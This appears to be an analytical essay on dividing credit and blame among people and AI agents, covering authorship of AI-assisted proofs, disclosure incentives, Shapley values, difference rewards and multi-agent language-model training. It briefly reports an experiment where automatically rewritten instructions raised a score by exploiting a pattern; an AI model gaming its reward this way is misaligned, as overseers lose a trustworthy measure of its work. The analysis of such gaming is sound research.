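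Buckmaster wants an independent investigation, which seems right because OpenAI holds most of the records and has an obvious interest in what they contain. The company says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, which would help with the question of steering but not training.

Even a complete investigation would leave some of the credit unsettled. Suppose it showed that no draft had reached the model or its operators. OpenAI would still have learned from the rumour that a problem of this kind might now be solvable, which is useful to know before spending millions of dollars. Without the rumour, OpenAI might have tried the problem a month later or used its computing time for something else. Anyone dividing the credit has to decide which of these alternatives to use as the baseline.

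### Whose name goes on the paper

A list of authors is a crude way to record all this, and the main current rules differ on who belongs on it. OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) recounts that an earlier post on the blog named the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof, and that Bubeck objected to singling out people "at the end of the funnel". The objection is fair, because the person nearest the result can get too much praise, as well as too much blame. But when only the company is named, readers don't know whom to ask about a doubtful step, and the employees have no authorship credit to show their next employer.

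Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, *Quanta Magazine* reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). This at least tells readers how the argument came about, but it conflicts with the position of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which most publishers follow. According to Computational Complexity, the committee says that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper.

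The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors reaches a similar result by requiring an author to contribute to the research, help draft the paper, approve the final version and be accountable for all of it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues thought in 2023 that a language model could arguably meet the first two requirements. But it couldn't be accountable, which is why *Nature* and *Science* refused to list models as authors.

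The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) reserves authorship for humans. Thousands of mathematicians have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union endorses it. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* describes the restriction as a political position that doesn't follow logically from the concept of an author. Several mathematicians had refused to sign because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof could sometimes deserve authorship.

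Their case is stronger in mathematics than in medicine, because software such as Lean can check a formal proof without anyone vouching for it. But Lean can't check whether the central idea came from somebody else's draft, so somebody still has to be accountable for that even when the proof is certainly correct.

A contributor statement can describe different kinds of contribution separately instead of putting everyone in one list of names. For the Navier–Stokes proof, it could credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with developing the forcing approach, the internal model with finding the proof, and GPT‑6 Astra with the Lean version. It could also name the staff who chose the problems and moved agents between them, and mention that a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge helped prompt the attempt. The company could then take responsibility for the paper without claiming credit for every idea in it.

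Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend that a paper state whether, how and why its authors used a language model, with the prompts and the resulting text in an appendix. They wouldn't require this for a title or a few rephrased sentences. They had used ChatGPT to brainstorm, so they followed their own rule. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, too many for an appendix, so a short account and a preserved log would be more useful.

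### When disclosure costs credit

Contributor statements are reliable only if contributors are honest. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked every new paper in two fields of mathematics during one week in September and recorded whether it had an AI statement and what that statement disclosed. According to *Quanta Magazine*'s article on authorship, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November. Neither method distinguishes authors who didn't use AI from those who used it without disclosing it.

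In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of AI use, and he opens with his own. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, to recall words from their definitions and to help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself. This detail protects his credit for the writing, which a bare "I used AI" would put in doubt. People who let a model write the text have less reason to be this specific.

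What people do depends partly on how much they lose by admitting that an AI helped. Suppose a researcher measures credit and effort in the same units and can write a paper in several ways.

| How she writes the paper | Her credit | Her effort | What she gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| With a colleague, sharing 16 equally | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| With AI, if readers give her full credit | 13 | 4 | 9 |
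| With AI, if disclosure costs her 2 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| With AI, if disclosure costs her 5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

If disclosing AI use reduces her credit by 2, she can be honest and still do better than by working alone. If it reduces her credit by 5, an honest researcher will avoid AI and write a less valuable paper, while a dishonest one will use it and hide it. If she would lose all her credit when caught, hiding AI use beats working alone whenever the chance of discovery is below 23%. If disclosure reduces her credit by only 2, hiding beats disclosing only when that chance is below 15%. Readers who punish disclosure heavily therefore give authors more reason to hide AI use. But readers can't ignore AI use either, because an author who did less may deserve less credit.

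### Deciding whether to collaborate

The table's second row shows how the division of credit can prevent a good collaboration. Together, the researcher and her colleague would produce a paper worth 16 with a total effort of 6, a gain of 10. She would gain 6 by working alone but only 5 by collaborating for half the credit, so she doesn't invite him. She would need more than 9/16 of the credit, or about 56%, for the collaboration to be worthwhile. In a business, the colleague could pay her to share the project. But researchers can't respectably sell credit for a proof, and mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, so the order of names can't show a 60–40 split.

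*You, Me, or We?* models this choice as a project leader's decision whether to share a project's value with a partner. When the two divide the value in fixed proportions, as co-authors often do, the leader forms a team too rarely. The paper calls this "project hoarding" and finds that it appears to do more damage than the hidden effort that Holmström worried about. Bonuses for hard work within a team have no effect if the leader never forms one.

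People don't have to share credit with an AI agent, which makes it an attractive partner for someone who would otherwise keep a project to themselves. The project may benefit, but a human colleague also becomes easier to leave out. In the example, the researcher would choose AI over the colleague even if she lost 2 through disclosure, although the paper with the colleague would be worth more.

The company behind the agent may still want credit, and fear of this can deter people from working with AI. When students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI on open problems, Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged $1 million in computing credits. Several thousand people signed a letter of protest, partly because they feared that AI companies would take credit for the students' work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that both companies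 later dropped out and the organisers changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results. The prospect of losing credit didn't deter everyone, since about 2,000 people had applied to take part or judge.

Tao worries that the Navier–Stokes dispute will make researchers more secretive. If a rumour is enough to make a company put thousands of agents on a problem, a mathematician with a promising idea has good reason not to mention it to anyone, including people who could help. In a Mastodon post quoted by Live Science, Tao wrote that this would reverse "centuries of traditions of open science". Clear credit for an early idea would reduce the danger, provided people trusted that they would keep the credit if somebody else finished a proof first. But even a fair rule can encourage the wrong choice. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves this for creators who can reach the same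 result in more than one way.

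## Whether attribution makes oversight better

Correctly dividing responsibility for the lost $100,000 makes the next payment safer only if the division changes something, such as what people earn, how a developer trains its agents, or how carefully the clerk checks. Even a division that everyone accepts as fair can lead people to act in ways that make payments less safe.

### When fair credit leads to worse work

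Suppose a programmer can write her own code for a new feature, which would be worth 0.1 to her firm, or reuse a colleague's library, which would be worth 1. She picks whichever earns her more credit. Doron-Arad and Mossel proved that no credit rule can always lead creators like her to the most valuable option if it never gives negative credit and keeps Shapley's efficiency, additivity and null player axioms. The first two axioms are the same as before, but the null player axiom now gives nothing to people who couldn't have added value to any version of the product.

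The proof first shows that the options she rejected can't affect anyone's credit. Suppose she reuses the library. A list of what every group of people could contribute to each version of the feature can be split into two parts, one for the version she made and one for the versions she rejected. In the second part, the feature she made is worth zero. By efficiency, the credits from that part add up to zero, and since none can be negative, they are all zero. By additivity, each person's credit is the sum of their credits from the two parts, so it is the same as if the version she made had been the only one possible.

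The library is worth 1 with or without her, so she adds nothing to that version and earns nothing. Nobody else contributes to her own code, so she earns the full 0.1 for it. She therefore writes her own, worse code, and the firm loses 90% of the value it could have had. The proof still works if her code is worth 0.001, so the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

Additivity is the easiest of the three axioms to reject, but a weaker axiom leads to the same result. It requires only that overlapping contributions don't earn extra credit when the firm considers them together. The two parts of the list don't overlap, so nobody can earn more from the whole list than from the first part alone. Both sets of credits add up to the value of the finished product, so nobody can earn less either.

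Doron-Arad and Mossel also give a rule that avoids the problem. It divides the value of the finished product equally among everyone who could have contributed to any version of it.

| What the programmer does | Value to the firm | Her credit under a fair rule | Her credit under the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes her own code | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Reuses the library | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

She now earns half of whatever she produces, so she reuses the library. But the shares are no longer additive. Suppose she builds a feature worth 1 on her own and her colleague builds another worth 3. They earn 1 and 3 if the firm assesses the features separately, but 2 each if it treats them as one project, so she has a reason to argue that they are one project.

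The equal split also credits people whose work nobody used. In 1735 Leonhard Euler found the sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … using Newton's identities, and a much later proof uses the Pythagorean theorem instead. Under the equal split, Pythagoras would get as much credit for Euler's result as Newton would. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare the rule to a list of citations, which acknowledges earlier work without quantifying its contribution.

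The example depends on treating reuse as no contribution at all. In practice, somebody has to find the library, test it and connect it to the product. If the library is worthless to the firm until the programmer does this, her Shapley value is 0.5, so she reuses it. But she would still write her own code if that were worth 0.6. The model also leaves out effort, and many programmers reuse code because it saves them time.

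A similar conflict can arise for the payments clerk, who stops about 18 errors in 1,000 payments and could claim credit for all of them. Suppose the clerk notices that all 20 of the agent's errors come from one invoice layout, and that the developer could prevent them if it knew. The repair needs both the clerk's report and the developer's work, so the Shapley value credits each with 10. The clerk would get more credit by keeping quiet and continuing to catch 18 errors, so the firm has to credit the clerk with at least 18 to encourage the report. If the developer still gets its 10, the firm gives credit for 28 errors when only 20 were prevented.

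### When blame favours the worse design

Shares of blame can have the same effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues call a rule performance-monotonic if a party's blame never rises when it switches to conduct that improves the result while everyone else's conduct stays the same. The Shapley value is not performance-monotonic. Suppose a developer can build a payments agent in two ways. The table shows what the firm saves per day, in thousands of dollars.

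| Design | With a careless clerk | With a careful clerk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends doubtful payments to the clerk | 5 | 10 |
| The agent decides everything itself | 6 | 6 |

Because the clerk is careless, the second design is better for the firm. Triantafyllou and colleagues measure blame against the best the team could have done, which is 10. With the first design, the team falls 5 short, and the developer's Shapley share is 0.5. With the second, the team falls 4 short, but the developer's share is 2, because that design also rules out what a careful clerk could have achieved. A developer that wants to avoid blame will therefore build the first design, even though it is worse for the firm.

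Their own rule, average participation, passes it, reducing the developer's blame from 1.17 to 0.67 when the developer switches to the second design. But it assigns only 1.33 of the total loss of 4. The Shapley shares are easier to defend if the firm can soon make the clerk careful, since the first design would then save much more.

### Rewards that don't have to add up

Developers of AI agents can avoid much of this difficulty, because the rewards they use in training don't have to add up to anything. One such reward is the *difference reward*, which Malenfant traces to work by Tumer and colleagues in 2002. It is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if one agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing:

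Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with aᵢ replaced by the default)

G is the team's result, a is the list of everyone's actions, and aᵢ is the action of agent i. Suppose two AI agents inspect a payment, and the result is 1 if the money is safe and 0 if it isn't.

| Case | Team's result | Each agent's difference reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money is safe only if both agents do their part | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either agent is enough | 1 | 0 | 0 |

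Neither sum equals the result. But the amount subtracted doesn't depend on what agent i did, so anything the agent does to raise the team's result by 1 also raises its own reward by 1. Each agent therefore gets the full return that Holmström's theorem requires. Because the reward is in points rather than money, the rewards can total 2 for a result worth 1 without anyone having to fund the difference.

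Under the same rule, if two paid clerks were both needed to save $100,000, the firm would owe them $200,000 in total. If either clerk alone would have been enough, it would owe them nothing, even though both had done the work. The firm could recover the extra $100,000 by charging each clerk a fixed fee in advance, but few clerks could pay it.

Rewarding every AI agent for the team's whole result would create the same incentive but slow learning. An agent that did nothing useful gets a high reward whenever its partner succeeds, so it needs many attempts to learn that its own actions made no difference. Subtracting the result the team would have achieved without the agent's contribution removes some of this noise.

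Subtracting a number b from the reward also doesn't distort what the agent learns on average, as long as b doesn't depend on the agent's action. Many training methods adjust an agent in proportion to the reward times ∇log π(a), where π(a) is the agent's probability of choosing action a, and ∇ is the direction of adjustment that raises the quantity after it fastest. Subtracting b changes the average adjustment by −b Σ π(a)∇log π(a) = −b Σ ∇π(a) = −b∇1 = 0, because the probabilities always add up to 1.

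### From COMA to teams of language models

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues used this idea in a method called COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients. During training, a network called a critic estimates the value of all the agents' actions together. For each agent, COMA subtracts from this estimate the average value of the actions that agent might have taken, with the others' actions fixed. Suppose an agent picks the right account 70% of the time, and the result is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.7, so COMA gives the agent 0.3 for picking the right account and −0.7 for picking the wrong one.

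COMA suits agents that choose from a short list of actions. A language model's action can be a page of reasoning, and nobody can average over every page it might have written. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, instead compared results with and without the page. They trained pairs of models on mathematics problems. A "Thinker" writes out some reasoning, and a "Solver" reads it and gives the answer. The Solver also answers the same problem without the Thinker's help, and the Thinker's credit is the score with help minus the score without it. The Thinker therefore gets no credit for helping with a problem the Solver could already do, and loses points for misleading it. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward combines the two scores.

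The table compares this method with giving both models the same reward. It shows the percentage of problems the pair solved on two tests.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, individual credit | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, individual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
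| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The gains on MATH500 are consistent but small. The AMC23 scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies that the test has only 40 problems, so even a 10-point change is four problems. Li and colleagues ran each comparison once. Individual credit also needed extra computation to score the Solver's solo answers. With a different training algorithm, individual credit lowered the MATH500 score of another model, OLMo 3 7B, from 87.0 to 84.4.

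Li and colleagues also had the models rate themselves and each other. A model with a higher share of the ratings gets a slightly larger reward when the answer is right and a slightly larger penalty when it is wrong, so inflating its own rating helps a model only if the answer is right. This method did as well as individual credit on some tests and worse on others.

Researchers have also tried to apply the Shapley value to such systems. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses it to set payments between self-interested language-model agents, but has the agents negotiate over their contributions because they often can't predict what their work in a long task will be worth. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes turning Shapley shares into training rewards as an open problem.

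*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method that tries to assign credit in a system where a planner divides a question among workers that search the web or run code. SHARP removes one worker's contribution at a time and records the change in the result. Although its name includes "Shapley", this is a difference reward, so the credits needn't add up to the total. The planner gets a fraction of its workers' average positive credit.

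On MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 50.8%. Training took about twice as long, at 1,345 seconds per batch instead of 684. But the trained system used about 9% less text per question, so over enough questions the savings could offset the longer training. Crediting only the planner added 0.6 points and crediting only the workers added 1.0, but crediting both added 3.8, more than the two separate gains combined.

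One of the paper's examples shows how attribution can spread a scoring mistake. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties didn't yet exist. Without this report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which the test counted as correct. SHARP therefore classed the worker as harmful and would have penalised it for being right. Dividing credit more precisely can't correct a wrong measure of success, and it can do more damage by directing the penalty at the one agent that was right.

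Other recent methods improve the comparison itself. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, return a single model to the point where its reasoning seems to have gone wrong and let it continue several times from there. This worked better than giving every step the same credit. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) changes a decision but keeps chance events as they were in the original run, as a structural causal model does. An agent therefore can't get credit because a supplier's website happened to work the second time.

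Malenfant's CREDIT method targets the failure in his earlier experiment, where automatically rewritten instructions raised the score by exploiting a pattern. It builds situations that look identical to an agent but differ in a hidden fact, then replays each one with and without the agent asking for information. An agent that guesses from appearances will fail in some of these situations, so success is credited to asking.

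### Whether accountability makes people check

Even without a training reward, people may check their work more carefully because they expect to answer for it. Psychologists distinguish accountability for the result, where others judge whether a person's decision was right, from accountability for the process, where the person has to justify how they reached it.

*AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on accountability for results. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that access to the advice cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%, and accuracy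 from 27% to 9%. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the advice less, answered more accurately and declined more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

For a payments clerk, "I don't know" means holding a payment until somebody phones the supplier, so a penalty for errors might well lead to more phone calls. The experiments can't show whether that would be worthwhile, because the AI's advice in them was always wrong and participants were always better off relying on it less. Douer and Meyer's students had a machine that was usually right, and they did worse by trusting themselves too much.

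Simply telling people that they are responsible may not improve their oversight. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI system. They told one group that the system could make errors, reminded another that it was responsible for the decision, and gave a third only general information. The warning about errors led to more checking, but the reminder about responsibility didn't. People who checked more also chose better applicants. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* provides evidence that such warnings also reduce the bias people pick up from an AI system.

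Older research was more hopeful about responsibility. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested accountability as a remedy for over-reliance on automated aids. Kupfer and colleagues cite a later flight-simulator study in which people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions relied less blindly on automation. The results may differ because Kupfer's reminder carried no consequences. In another flight-simulator study, crews were as prone to over-reliance as people working alone, so adding a second reviewer isn't a dependable substitute for accountability.

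There is less evidence on accountability for the process. León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people coordinate with an AI agent and told half of them to expect to justify their strategy (*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*). That group shared more resources, but sharing with an agent is different from checking its work. In experiments without AI, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen found no benefit from having to explain one's reasoning (*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*).

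These results don't settle which kind of accountability a firm should use. Judging the clerk by results punishes them for bad luck, while judging the process avoids this but may teach them to produce good explanations instead of good checks. A trial registered as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* is varying people's accountability for an AI forecasting tool's errors separately from their trust in it, and is expected to run until December 2027.

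A firm can run its own trial sooner. It could randomly assign clerks to explain some of their decisions, to earn a bonus for good results, or to carry on as before, and then compare how many sentinel errors each group catches. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, it would need about 93 sentinels per group, or about 1,900 items per group if 5% of items are sentinels. It would need more if some clerks catch far more errors than others, but a large payments department could still finish within weeks.

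### Testing an attribution scheme

Before a firm uses shares to decide anybody's pay, it should give the log and its written rule to two outsiders and see whether they calculate the same shares. If they don't, the rule may have left out a baseline, such as the catch rate of a proper check. If the firm measures an agent's contribution by removing the agent, it also needs to state what it assumes happens next. A worker looks essential if the planner has to manage without its report, but much less so if the planner can ask another worker, and an outsider can't reproduce the credit without knowing which the firm assumed.

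The firm should also recalculate the shares after splitting one party into several and merging others, because the Shapley value can change with how the parties are counted. Difference rewards are even more sensitive to the count. An agent whose work is essential gets a reward of 1. If the developer runs two copies of it and either would be enough, both get 0, although the team's result is the same. A firm that then switched off every agent with a score of 0 would lose that result.

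To test whether people can game the scheme, the firm can pay somebody to try to raise their own share without improving the result. One way to do this is to become harder to replace. Suppose the payments department would run 90% as well without one clerk, so the clerk's difference reward is 10% of the result. If the clerk deletes the notes a replacement would need, the department would run only 50% as well without the clerk, and the reward rises to 50%. The difference reward gives the right incentive only when people can't affect the result the firm would get without them.

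A scheme can pass all of these tests and still achieve nothing if it assigns the loss to people who can't prevent the next one. For example, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes providers responsible for enabling reviewers to be aware that they may rely on the AI too much. But deployers control many of the causes of over-reliance, such as how the organisation motivates its reviewers and arranges their work. A provider can put a warning on the clerk's screen but can't reduce the number of payments the clerk has to handle, which is 1,000 a day.

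The investigator should therefore write, next to each party's share of responsibility, one change that party could make and how many wrong payments the change would prevent. If nobody on the list could have put the account number on the clerk's screen, the investigator has left somebody out.
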